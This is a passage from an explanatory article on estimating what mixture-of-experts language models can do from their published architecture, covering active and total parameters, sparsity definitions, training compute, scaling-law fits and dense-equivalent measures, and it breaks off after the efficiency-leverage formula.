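# Forecasting the capability of mixture-of-experts models from their published architecture

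## What do the published specifications of a mixture-of-experts model say?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network that divides part of its weights into many separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each piece of input. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) traces the idea to work by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues in the early 1990s, and dates its first large success in deep learning to 2017, when Shazeer and colleagues placed an expert layer inside a machine-translation model. GShard (2020) and the Switch Transformer (2021) then brought expert layers into the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Many large models with published weights now use this design, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and Grok-1.

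The size of a mixture-of-experts model is ambiguous because the model uses only some of its weights (its parameters) for each token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so it has one size. DeepSeek-V3 stores 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. Anyone who downloads the model can work out both numbers before testing it, and forecasters would like to know how much they can infer from them about what the model can do. Part of the difficulty is that researchers use the same words for different quantities.

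### How a token passes through an expert layer

A transformer is a stack of layers. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 of them and represents each token as a vector of 7,168 numbers. Each layer first applies attention, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small component called the router chooses among them.

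The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report (DeepSeek, 2024) gives the router's equations. The router takes the dot product of the token's vector with each expert's vector and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. It keeps the 8 highest of 256 scores and rescales them to add up to one. Only those 8 experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its rescaled score. The layer also has one shared expert that processes every token, and its output goes into the sum at full weight. The older routers that Fedus and colleagues describe normalise the scores over all experts before picking the best few, but the result is again a weighted sum.

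Without correction, a router can send most tokens to a few experts. DeepSeek counters this by adding a small bias to each expert's score during selection, lowering it for overloaded experts and raising it for underused ones. Which experts run therefore depends on both the token and the experts' load, but every token uses exactly nine experts in every MoE layer, so a reader can calculate the amount of arithmetic in advance.

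### Total size, active size and sparsity

Total parameters, written N, are all the weights a model stores. Active parameters, N_a, are the weights that process one token, and the active share is N_a divided by N. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, an active share of 5.5%.

Both counts can be calculated from the configuration file, a short list of the model's dimensions that comes with the weights. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) goes through DeepSeek-V3 layer by layer. One expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, about 44 million weights. Each MoE layer has 257 experts with 11.3 billion weights in total, plus 187 million for attention and fewer than 2 million for the router. The model has 58 such layers, three dense layers at the start, and two large tables that turn tokens into vectors and back, for a total of 671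 billion weights. Counting only 9 experts per MoE layer instead of 257 leaves about 37 billion (calculated from the same dimensions). Those nine experts have exactly as many weights as the feed-forward network in a dense layer, 396 million, so an MoE layer takes about as much computation per token as a dense layer while drawing on a pool of experts almost thirty times larger.

Published parameter totals for the same model can differ because they count different components. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 at 685 billion parameters, which includes a 14-billion-parameter module that predicts an additional token ahead. This two per cent difference is too small to matter for forecasting.

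Papers define "sparsity" in different ways. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a scaling study from Apple, defines it as the share of experts that stay idle, which is 248 of 256, or 96.9%, for DeepSeek-V3. Its abstract instead describes sparsity as the fraction of inactive parameters, which would be 94.5%. *MoE-CAP* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the systems that run these models, defines it as active over total parameters, which gives 5.5% for the same model and a lower number for a sparser one. It also uses "high sparsity" to mean that few experts run, which contradicts its own definition. The Megatron Core paper uses the ratio of total to active parameters, about 18 to 1. From here on, sparsity means the share of idle experts unless stated otherwise.

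This matters because the quantity is used in formulas. The scaling law of Abnar and colleagues contains the term 1 − S, where S is sparsity, which they offer as a rough estimate of the active share. Its accuracy depends on the model. The sizes and expert counts below come from Jiang and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Total | Active | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | 1 − S | Active share |
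|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141B | 39B | 8 | 2 | 25% | 27.7% |
| DBRX | 132B | 36B | 16 | 4 | 25% | 27.3% |
| Grok-1 | 314B | 77B | 8 | 2 | 25% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B | 22B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (same sizes as V3) | 671B | 37B | 256 | 8 + 1 shared | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Snowflake Arctic | 480B | 17B | 128 | 2 | 1.6% | 3.5% |

The estimate is good for models with a few large experts. For the sparsest models it is too low by a factor of about two, because attention, shared experts and dense layers run for every token regardless of how many experts are idle. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits the same formula as Abnar and colleagues but notes that it uses yet another definition of S, so the constants fitted in one study can't be used in the other.

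Granularity is a separate property that describes how finely a model divides its experts at the same total size. Mixtral 8x22B has 8 experts per layer of about 0.3 billion parameters each, Snowflake Arctic has 128 of about 0.15 billion, and DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts of 0.044 billion. One way to measure granularity is to divide the width of an ordinary dense feed-forward layer by the width of one expert. For DeepSeek-V3, this is 18,432 / 2,048 = 9.

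### From a configuration file to compute per token

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition, and is the unit of computing work. When a vector passes through a matrix, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A model in use therefore needs about 2 FLOP per token for each weight it touches, which is 2 × N for a dense model and 2 × N_a for an MoE model. Jiang and colleagues calculate the total from a configuration file by adding the FLOP for attention, twice the router's parameters, and twice the parameters of one expert times the number of experts that run. For DeepSeek-V3, 2 × N_a gives 2 × 37 billion, or 74 billion FLOP per token.

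Training takes about three times as much compute per token as a forward pass alone, because it adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every weight and takes roughly twice the compute of the forward pass. Abnar and colleagues therefore estimate training compute as 6 × N_a × D, where N_a is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

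The shortcut 6 × N_a slightly overcounts, because it includes the 0.9 billion active parameters in the table that turns each incoming token into a vector, where the model only looks up a row and does no multiplication. Its larger error is leaving out part of the compute for attention. Attention compares each token with all the tokens before it by multiplying vectors with one another instead of with stored weights, so a parameter count doesn't include these operations. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), who work at DeepSeek, report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training takes about 250 billion FLOP per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens, whereas 6 × N_a gives 222 billion.

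DeepSeek's published dimensions are enough to check that this explains the gap. The model has 128 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. For each earlier token, each head compares 192 numbers and then adds up 128 more, at 2 FLOP per number. That is about 82,000 FLOP per layer and 5 million over 61 layers. A token in a 4,096-token sequence has about 2,048 tokens before it on average, and training triples the computation, so these operations take 31 billion FLOP per token. The weights contribute 220 billion, excluding the lookup table, for a total of 251 billion.

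With the company's figure, training compute rises to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.9 × 10^24 using its own cost formulas. The three estimates agree within a factor of 1.3, which is close for a quantity that differs between models by orders of magnitude, so the shortcut is good enough for estimating training compute.

The 2 × N estimate is less accurate for a model in use, where contexts are long. At 5 million FLOP per earlier token, attention in DeepSeek-V3 takes at least as much computation as all the weights together once a token has about 15,000 predecessors, and more than eight times as much at the model's limit of 128,000 tokens (both calculated as above). *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) gives 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP for reading a million-token text with Llama 3 405B, a dense model, and 2 × N accounts for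 only a sixth of that. For the same reason, *Inference economics of language models* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, adds attention arithmetic and the reading of stored context to its simple cost model. The figure of 74 billion FLOP therefore describes DeepSeek-V3 answering a short question, but it is much less accurate when the model works through a large collection of files, as many newer benchmarks require.

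### Why total size sets the memory

An idle expert must stay in memory because the next token may need it. DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight and 1.3 terabytes at two, while a dense model with the same compute per token would take up 37 or 74 gigabytes. *The qs Inequality* (2026), a study of what MoE models cost to run, adds that the experts take up fast memory that could otherwise hold the stored context of users' conversations. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70 kilobytes of context per token according to Zhao and colleagues, against 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, a full 128,000-token conversation takes about 9 gigabytes, and a hundred of them take about 900.

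A single user can keep the idle experts in cheaper, slower memory, but this gets harder as more users share the machine, because different tokens use different experts. Jiang and colleagues found that a batch of eight requests activates 18% of DeepSeek-R1's parameters, more than three times the share for a single token. The active size counts only the parameters that one token uses, so hardware that serves many people at once reads far more of the model than that. The owner of the hardware pays for both the active and the total size, in proportions that depend on how it is used, which is one reason price is an imprecise guide to either.

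### What the specification leaves out

A configuration file does not include the number of training tokens. DeepSeek disclosed it, but other makers may not. A forecaster can then estimate it with a rule of thumb from work on dense models, about 20 training tokens per parameter. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* applies the rule to DeepSeek-V3's total size and gets 13.4 trillion, close to the real 14.8 trillion. Applying the rule to the active size gives 0.74 trillion, which is too low by a factor of 20. Total and active size are the same in a dense model, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them, and one lucky match is weak evidence for using the total.

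The file also contains nothing about the training data or post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. DeepSeek reports that it used a higher proportion of mathematics and code than for its previous model, but gives no percentages. It also reports that post-training took only 5,000 of 2.79 million GPU hours, yet credits material distilled from its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and used in post-training with a notable improvement in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, so any formula that takes only the architecture as input must give the two models the same score.

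A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, often at length, and each token of that working requires another pass through the network. Abnar and colleagues describe this as a way of adding FLOP without adding parameters. A model that uses 74 billion FLOP per token and thinks for 10,000 tokens uses at least 7 × 10^14 FLOP on one answer, but its configuration file doesn't determine how many tokens it thinks for.

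Together, these omitted factors can matter more than size. In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on a widely used capability index. That was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion, and a DeepSeek V4 Pro release with 1.7 trillion. Willison chose this comparison because it astonished him, so it does not show how often this happens.

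### What counts as capability

The most basic measure is loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, predict loss. Loss is precise within one set of experiments, but comparing it between models from different makers needs care, because each maker splits text into tokens differently and longer tokens are harder to predict. DeepSeek therefore converts its figures to bits per byte of text.

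People who use models care more about benchmarks, which are scored sets of questions or tasks. DeepSeek-V3 got 88.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and 59.1% on GPQA, a harder test in the sciences. Epoch AI finds that individual benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and the benchmark no longer separates good models from better ones.

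A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score, most simply as a weighted average. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, describes version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, current in November 2026, as nine tests in four categories worth 25% each. Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks with a different method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). This method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, using item response theory, a technique from educational testing. Scores from models tested on the same two benchmarks link those benchmarks. For example, GPT-5 mini at medium effort scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, which indicates that FrontierMath is harder. With enough of these overlaps, two models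 that were never given the same test can be placed on the same scale. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), which checked the index.

Scores from different versions of an index are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis issued nine versions of its index between January and November 2026. Version 5.0, in October, dropped four tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, and added three. Even the minor update that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in August, which mostly repaired the grading, raised scores slightly. A 52 from August is therefore not equivalent to a 52 from November, and a line fitted through both would partly reflect changes to the test. Epoch's index has a milder form of this problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a "rough plan" to keep the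 scores of the two anchor models fixed as new benchmarks are added, so every other model's score can change. Sebastian Raschka, who republishes the Artificial Analysis scores in an online gallery, records the date of each data pull because scores can change between versions.

### How to judge a fitted line

Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* page charts its index against total and against active parameters. The usual measure of how well a line fits such a chart is R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, from 0 to 1. R² depends heavily on which models are in the sample. A formula with the same typical error will have a higher R² on models from one billion to one trillion parameters than on ten models of similar size, so a forecaster can't tell from an R² of 0.8 how far off the next estimate will be. For a quantity such as size or compute, the forecaster can use fold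 error, which is the factor by which an estimate misses, with half and double the true value both counting as 2×. The shortcut for DeepSeek-V3's training compute has a fold error of 1.1× when measured against DeepSeek's own cost figure.

Either number makes a formula look more accurate than it is when the same models are used to fit and test it. A held-out test checks the formula on models left out of the fit. Abnar and colleagues ran such a test and got a mean squared error of 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical miss of 0.01 in loss. The choice of held-out models also matters. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* holds out its largest models by active parameters, so the formula has to extrapolate beyond the sizes it was fitted to. Anyone forecasting a model larger than those already released has to do the same.

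## How does training loss depend on total size, active size and training data?

The training loss of a dense model depends mostly on two numbers, how many parameters it has and how many tokens it trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted this relation in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a study that researchers usually call Chinchilla after the model it introduced:

L = m × N^μ + n × D^ν + c

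L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to many training runs. The exponents μ and ν are negative, so the first term shrinks as the model grows and the second shrinks as it trains on more text. The loss can't fall below c, because even a perfect model can't predict every next word with certainty.

Training a dense model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so at a fixed compute budget, doubling the parameters halves the number of tokens the model can train on. Loss is higher when the model is too small to fit the data well or too large to train on enough of it. The model with the lowest loss for the budget is called compute-optimal.

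The training compute of an MoE model depends on its active parameters, but what it can learn may depend on all its parameters. Scaling laws for MoE models differ mainly in where the active and total parameter counts appear in the formula.

### Why the gains from experts seemed to shrink

Clark and colleagues (2022) fitted one of the first such laws in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. They varied the size of the model and the number of experts, and trained every model on the same dataset. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, give the formula as

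L = a × Ê^δ × N_a^(α + γ ln Ê)

N_a is the number of active parameters and Ê is an adjusted count of the experts in each layer. The adjustment accounts for the overhead of having experts, which can cancel the benefit of having only a few, and for diminishing returns from having very many. With the constants that Ludziejewski and colleagues later fitted, Ê is 2.1 for a dense model and 30 for a model with 32 experts, and it cannot exceed 290.

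In the later fit, α is negative, so larger models have lower loss, but γ is positive, so adding experts moves the exponent on N_a towards zero. Extra experts therefore help a small model a lot and a large one less. This explains Clark and colleagues' conclusion that models with experts are more efficient than dense ones only up to a certain size. If they are right, the total parameter count of a very large model would add little to what a forecaster already knew from its active size.

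The formula has no term for training tokens because every model was trained on the same number. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, attributed part of the shrinking gains to this choice. Larger models need more training text, so when training length is fixed, the largest models are the most undertrained, and extra experts add weights that there is too little data to train well. They attributed another part to expert size, because each expert was as large as the whole feed-forward network of a dense model. Splitting experts into smaller ones lets the router choose a more specific combination for each token at the same compute. When they varied both granularity and training length, MoE models beat dense ones at every compute budget, according to the summary by Abnar and colleagues.

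### A formula with experts and training tokens

Ludziejewski and colleagues combined these findings in one law:

L = a × Ê^δ × N_a^(α + γ ln Ê) + b × Ê^ω × D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

The first term is Clark and colleagues' formula. The second has the same structure, with training tokens in place of active parameters. The full formula was fitted to over 280 runs on filtered educational web text, with up to 2.7 billion active parameters, 5 billion total parameters, 32 experts and 80 billion training tokens. Each token went to a single expert as large as a dense model's feed-forward network, so the runs did not test how granularity affects loss.

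For any fixed number of experts, the law reduces to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with constants specific to that number. Going from a dense model to 32 experts weakens the size exponent from −0.182 to −0.156 and strengthens the data exponent from −0.197 to −0.265. Clark and colleagues observed the first change but could not detect the second because they used a fixed dataset.

Based on the published constants, the gain from adding experts shrinks with active size and grows with training data. With 4 billion training tokens, using four experts instead of one lowers the predicted loss by 0.06 for a model with 0.1 billion active parameters, but by only 0.03 for a model with 1 billion. If the larger model trains on 64 billion tokens, the gain rises to 0.05. All three cases lie within the range of the runs.

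The law also gives the best model for each budget. The table shows three compute-optimal models for a budget of 10^20 FLOP. The active sizes and token counts come from the paper, and the other columns are calculated from its formulas.

| Experts | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 1.7B | 1.7B | 9.7B | 6 | 2.59 |
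| 8 | 0.99B | 5.0B | 17B | 17 | 2.53 |
| 32 | 0.67B | 12B | 24.9B | 37 | 2.47 |

With more experts, the best model is larger in total and smaller in active parameters, and it trains on more text.

Ludziejewski and colleagues also used the same amount of compute to train a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters and two MoE models of the same total size, one with two experts and one with four. Both MoE models reached a lower loss, even when the dense model trained past its compute-optimal length. The MoE models also used 36% and 61% less compute per token. A forecaster who knew only total size could not tell the three models apart.

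The 30 runs with the lowest loss were held out for testing, and the typical error on them was 0.0039, compared with 0.0062 on the runs used for fitting. Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted the constants from many starting points and kept the fit with the lowest combined error on both sets. The held-out runs therefore influenced the choice of fit, which makes the test weaker than it looks.

### A formula with total size and sparsity

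DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 small experts, which the law above can't describe, because it assumes one large expert per token. Abnar and colleagues used sparsity instead, so their formula can take any combination of experts available and experts chosen:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

N is now the total number of parameters, and S is the share of experts that stay idle. The models were trained on RedPajama, a public collection of web pages, code and reference text, at sparsity levels from 0 to 98% and compute budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP.

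Two models trained with the same amount of compute, 10^20 FLOP, illustrate the formula. The first is dense, with 1 billion parameters, and can train on 16.7 billion tokens. The second has 8 billion total parameters and uses one expert in twenty, so its sparsity is 95%. Attention runs for every token, so its active share is a little above 5%, or about 0.5 billion parameters. Because this is half as many active parameters as the dense model has, it can train on twice as many tokens, 33.3 billion. The table gives the fitted constants and the contribution of each term to the predicted loss, calculated from those constants.

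| Term | With fitted constants | Dense, 1B | 95% sparse, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total size | 16,612.5 / N^0.5962 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Training data | 5,455.67 / D^0.3954 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Sparsity | 0.4598 × (1 − S)^0.1666 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Sparsity × size | 17.26 / ((1 − S)^0.1603 × N^0.1595) | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Floor | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Predicted loss | | 2.60 | 2.35 |

The total-size term shrinks quickly as models grow, from 0.28 at 0.1 billion parameters to 0.07 at 1 billion and 0.02 at 10 billion. Beyond a few billion parameters, nearly all the benefit of a larger total must therefore come through the other terms.

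The data term is the same function of token count as in a scaling law for dense models. Its value falls from 0.50 to 0.38 because the sparse model trains on twice as many tokens.

The two exponents in the fourth term, 0.1603 and 0.1595, are almost equal, so the term depends mainly on (1 − S) × N, which is roughly the number of active parameters. The sparse model has fewer active parameters, so this term adds 0.10 more to its loss.

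The sparsity term makes up for that. Abnar and colleagues wrote it as a fraction, but the fitted λ is negative, so the term shrinks as more experts stay idle. For a given active size, a sparser model stores more weights, and the smaller term lowers its predicted loss to reflect this. The term contributes 0.18 of the sparse model's 0.25 advantage, more than any other term.

### The best sparsity at a fixed budget

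Abnar and colleagues found the same pattern without relying on the formula. At each of their budgets, they fitted a surface that gives loss as a function of total size and sparsity. At any one sparsity, loss falls and then rises as the model gets larger, as it does for dense models. As sparsity increases, the lowest loss decreases and occurs at a larger total size and a smaller active size.

This happens because, as in the example above, leaving more experts idle reduces the compute per token, so the same compute budget covers more tokens. Adding experts at the same time restores the capacity that the model would otherwise lose. The comparison counts only arithmetic, and idle experts need none, so nothing in it limits this trade. Loss kept falling up to the highest sparsity that Abnar and colleagues tested. The gain was about the same at every budget, which supports Krajewski and colleagues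 over Clark and colleagues.

The result changes when total size is fixed, for example because the model has to fit on certain hardware. Leaving more experts idle still allows more training tokens, but nothing replaces the lost active parameters, so at some point the loss starts to rise. That point comes at a lower sparsity when there is more training compute. With little compute, a large model is short of training tokens and gains from being sparser, but with more compute it already has plenty of tokens and gains more from extra active parameters. For a model with 8 billion total parameters, the fitted formula gives a best sparsity of about 98% for 10^20 FLOP and 93% for 10^21 (calculated with 1 − S as the active share).

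The paper is inconsistent about how the best sparsity changes with the training budget. In one bullet of its discussion, the best sparsity rises as the budget grows, but in the main text and the appendix it falls. It also falls in the calculation and under the scaling law from Ludziejewski and colleagues. Under that law, the best choice for a machine with 24 gigabytes of memory is 16 experts at 10^21 FLOP, 4 at 10^22 and a dense model at 10^23.

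A large total size is therefore not always an advantage. Abnar and colleagues found that for models with up to about 0.5 billion total parameters, a dense model was best at most of their budgets. The fitted formula instead puts the best sparsity at that size between roughly 35% and 90%, depending on the budget (calculated as above). They fitted it only to compute-optimal models, so it is less reliable for the many released models whose sizes were chosen for other reasons.

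### How well the formula predicts new models

Abnar and colleagues first tested the surfaces, each of which covers a single budget, on held-out models similar to those used for fitting. The typical miss was 0.01. They gave the formula a harder test by fitting its constants without any of the models with 98% sparsity, then predicting the loss of those models. R² was 99% on the models used for fitting and 68% on the held-out models. The mean squared error rose from 0.00056 to 0.0058, so the typical miss grew from 0.02 to 0.08.

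An error of 0.08 is small compared with the 0.25 gap between the two models in the example, but large compared with the differences between sparse models. At 10^20 FLOP, the formula predicts that the best model with 98% sparsity has a loss only 0.05 lower than the best model with 95% (calculated from the fitted constants). The formula can therefore show that a very sparse model beats a dense one on the same budget, but it can't reliably rank two very sparse models. DeepSeek-V3 leaves 96.9% of its experts idle, which is above the 95% maximum in the fitted data.

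*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, an August 2026 paper by three Amazon researchers, re-tested the formula on roughly 150 MoE models trained from scratch, with 0.1 to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. It defined S as the share of inactive parameters, and held out the models with the most active parameters instead of the sparsest ones. The typical error was between 0.0002 and 0.0037, far smaller than in the test at 98% sparsity. The two results are compatible because the Amazon test extrapolates to larger models at sparsity levels already included in the fit. A forecast for a new model may need to extrapolate in both size and sparsity.

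To get errors this small, the Amazon researchers had to fit the formula separately for each level of granularity, and the constants changed considerably from one level to the next. The formula is therefore incomplete, because two models with the same total size, sparsity and training data can differ in loss if one has finer experts. They added granularity, written G, to the fourth term:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ × G^η) + e

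With this version, one set of constants covers all levels of granularity, and the typical error on the held-out largest models is 0.0078. The fitted η is 0.95, so finer experts reduce the penalty in this term almost in proportion to G. In the runs, loss fell as G went from 1 to 4 but levelled off or rose slightly at 8, whereas the formula predicts that it keeps falling. DeepSeek-V3 has a G of 9, close to where the formula and the runs disagree.

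The individual constants mean less than they seem to. λ is +0.125 in the Amazon fit and −0.167 in Abnar and colleagues' fit, so the third term raises predicted loss as sparsity increases in one formula and lowers it in the other, yet both formulas fit their own data. The Amazon researchers explain that their runs determine only two of the eleven constants separately, the exponents on training tokens and on granularity. Many combinations of the other nine fit about equally well.

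The two formulas' predictions are much closer than their constants. For a model with 0.5 billion active parameters and 33 billion training tokens, raising the total size from 1 to 10 billion parameters lowers the predicted loss by 0.18 in the formula of Abnar and colleagues and by 0.13 in the Amazon formula with G at 4 (calculated from the published constants). The drop comes mainly from the sparsity term in the first formula and entirely from the total-size term in the second. The drops differ partly because the two groups trained on different text, but both formulas predict that adding experts lowers the loss even when the model uses no more of them per token.

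The absolute loss values can't be compared in the same way. With unlimited size and data, a dense model would still have a loss of 1.40 under the formula of Abnar and colleagues, 1.36 under that of Ludziejewski and colleagues and 0.50 under the Amazon one. These minimum losses partly reflect the text and tokenizer that each group used. Ludziejewski and colleagues assume that architecture can't change the minimum, because it is a property of the text. In the other two formulas the minimum depends on sparsity, in opposite directions, because the third term does not shrink with more parameters or data. This difference hardly matters within the range of the runs, but it matters more as models get larger and the other terms shrink.

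### When memory and communication cost something

At a fixed budget, loss falls with sparsity only if the budget counts FLOP alone, which Abnar and colleagues list as a limitation. In practice, a developer has a number of chips for a number of days. Idle experts take up memory on those chips, and the chips do less useful arithmetic while each token's data travels to the chips that hold its experts and back.

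*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* combines the loss formula with a model of how fast a cluster can train each design. When the researchers counted only FLOP, they found, as Abnar and colleagues did, that the best sparsity was always the highest value in their data, which was 98.5% at a budget of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP. But 32 GPUs running for five days can't deliver that many FLOP to any model sparser than 96%. When they optimised for that cluster directly, the best sparsity was below the maximum, and the predicted loss was 0.031 lower than for the 98.5% model.

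Sparsity also increases the time per FLOP on larger clusters. On 512 GPUs, the sparsest design in one comparison took 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse. For 256 GPUs and 20 days, the best design had 14.5 billion active parameters and a sparsity of 95.6%, which implies about 330 billion parameters in total. It used 36% fewer FLOP than a denser design that used the GPUs more fully, but had a lower predicted loss. Across clusters of 128 to 1,024 GPUs and training times of 10 to 40 days, the best sparsity stayed between 91.5% and 96.3%, with no steady trend as cluster size or training time increased.

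DeepSeek-V3 has a sparsity of 94.5% by this definition, which is inside that range. Qwen3-235B (90.6%) and Snowflake Arctic (96.5%) are just outside it. This suggests that real costs explain the designs of large MoE models better than FLOP alone, but three models is a small sample, and the exact range depends on the hardware and software assumed.

They also tested their method on real runs with up to 250 billion total parameters, at 15 to 20 times the largest budget in the fitted data. The four designs ranked as predicted in how efficiently they used the chips. Of the two with the lowest predicted loss, one led for most of the run when measured by FLOP and the other when measured by chip time, although the curves nearly met towards the end. These runs support the ranking of designs but don't test the predicted loss values. The 256-GPU design above also uses about 150 times as much compute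 as the largest run used to fit the formula. The researchers say their evidence supports the general approach more than any particular design.

A model's sparsity therefore depends on its developer's cluster as well as the loss formula. Two companies with the same compute could reasonably choose different designs, so the design gives a forecaster poor evidence of how much compute went into the model.

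### The number that specifications leave out

All the laws after Clark and colleagues' need D, the number of training tokens, which a configuration file does not include.

The sparse model from the earlier example has 8 billion total parameters and 0.5 billion active ones. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know how many tokens it was trained on and uses the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Applying the rule to total size gives 160 billion tokens, for which the formula of Abnar and colleagues predicts a loss of 2.18. Applying it to active size gives 10 billion tokens and a loss of 2.58, about the same as for the dense model with 1 billion parameters (both losses are calculated from the fitted constants). The two predictions differ by 0.40, more than the 0.25 that the sparse design gained over the dense one, and both token counts are within the range that Abnar and colleagues used.

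A better rule would help only if developers trained MoE models at a consistent ratio of tokens to parameters, and the evidence suggests they don't. The first two rows below are models that the law of Ludziejewski and colleagues recommends, the third is the best design for 256 GPUs from *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, and the last is a real model. The ratios are calculated from the published figures.

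| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, best for 10^20 FLOP | 6 | 6 |
| 32 experts, best for 10^20 FLOP | 37 | 2 |
| 96 experts, best for 256 GPUs and 20 days | 98 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 22 |

Total size gives a narrower spread than active size, but the spread is still a factor of ten, partly because many developers deliberately train past the compute-optimal point. According to Abnar and colleagues, they do this because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. How far past that point they train depends on how much they expect people to use the model, which the architecture does not show.

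A forecaster who knows the training compute can divide it by 6 × N_a to get the number of tokens, but a configuration file doesn't include training compute either. The forecaster therefore has to get one of the two numbers from the developer or estimate it from outside evidence, such as the size of the developer's cluster and the length of the run. For the sparse model above, overestimating the number of tokens by a factor of two lowers the predicted loss by 0.09, and underestimating it by the same factor raises the predicted loss by 0.12. An estimate of D within a factor of two would therefore add an error not much larger than the formula's typical error of 0.08 at 98% sparsity.

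## How large a dense model is a sparse model equivalent to?

A predicted loss of 2.35 means little to anyone who doesn't work with the same text and tokenizer. The size of the dense model that would reach the same loss is easier to interpret, because researchers have trained dense models of many sizes and know roughly what each can do. This dense equivalent should be larger than the active size, since otherwise the idle experts would add nothing, and it probably can't exceed the total size. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the largest open-weight models, those limits are 49 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, which is too wide a range to be useful.

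### Efficiency leverage

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, proposed a measure for this. They belong to the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group, and they define efficiency leverage as

EL = C_dense / C_MoE

C_dense is the training compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, and C_MoE is what the MoE model needs to reach the same loss. If both train on the same number of tokens, the token counts cancel and EL is the dense model's compute per token divided by the MoE model's. Compute per token is roughly proportional to active parameters, so the dense equivalent has about EL × N_a parameters, where N_a is the MoE model's active parameter count.

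Tian and colleagues argue that this ratio should carry over between datasets better than a loss formula does. That is plausible, since hard text raises the loss of both models, but they did not test it because they ran all their experiments on one corpus.

They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, on compute budgets of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. They first searched for the best learning rate and batch size at each budget, because each expert learns from only part of a batch and MoE models therefore need larger batches than dense ones. Starting from a baseline that activated 2 of 64 experts plus one shared expert, they changed one property at a time. They trained every model on more than three times the compute-optimal number of tokens, to imitate what developers usually do.

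The share of active experts, A, had the largest effect. Shared experts count in both the active number and the total, so DeepSeek-V3 has an A of 9/257, or 3.5%. When Tian and colleagues kept compute per token constant and added idle experts, loss fell at every training budget, down to the lowest share they tried, 0.8%. A larger budget also raised the leverage of every design. They define granularity, G, as twice the width of a token's vector divided by the width of an expert. As they split experts into smaller ones, loss fell and then rose, and it was lowest at a G of around 12 at every budget. DeepSeek-V3 has a G of 7 by this definition and 9 by the one used earlier.

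Their fitted formula combines all three:

EL = (A + 0.0163)^−x, where x = 0.0761 log₁₀ C − 1.23 + 0.117 log₂ G − 0.0167 (log₂ G)²

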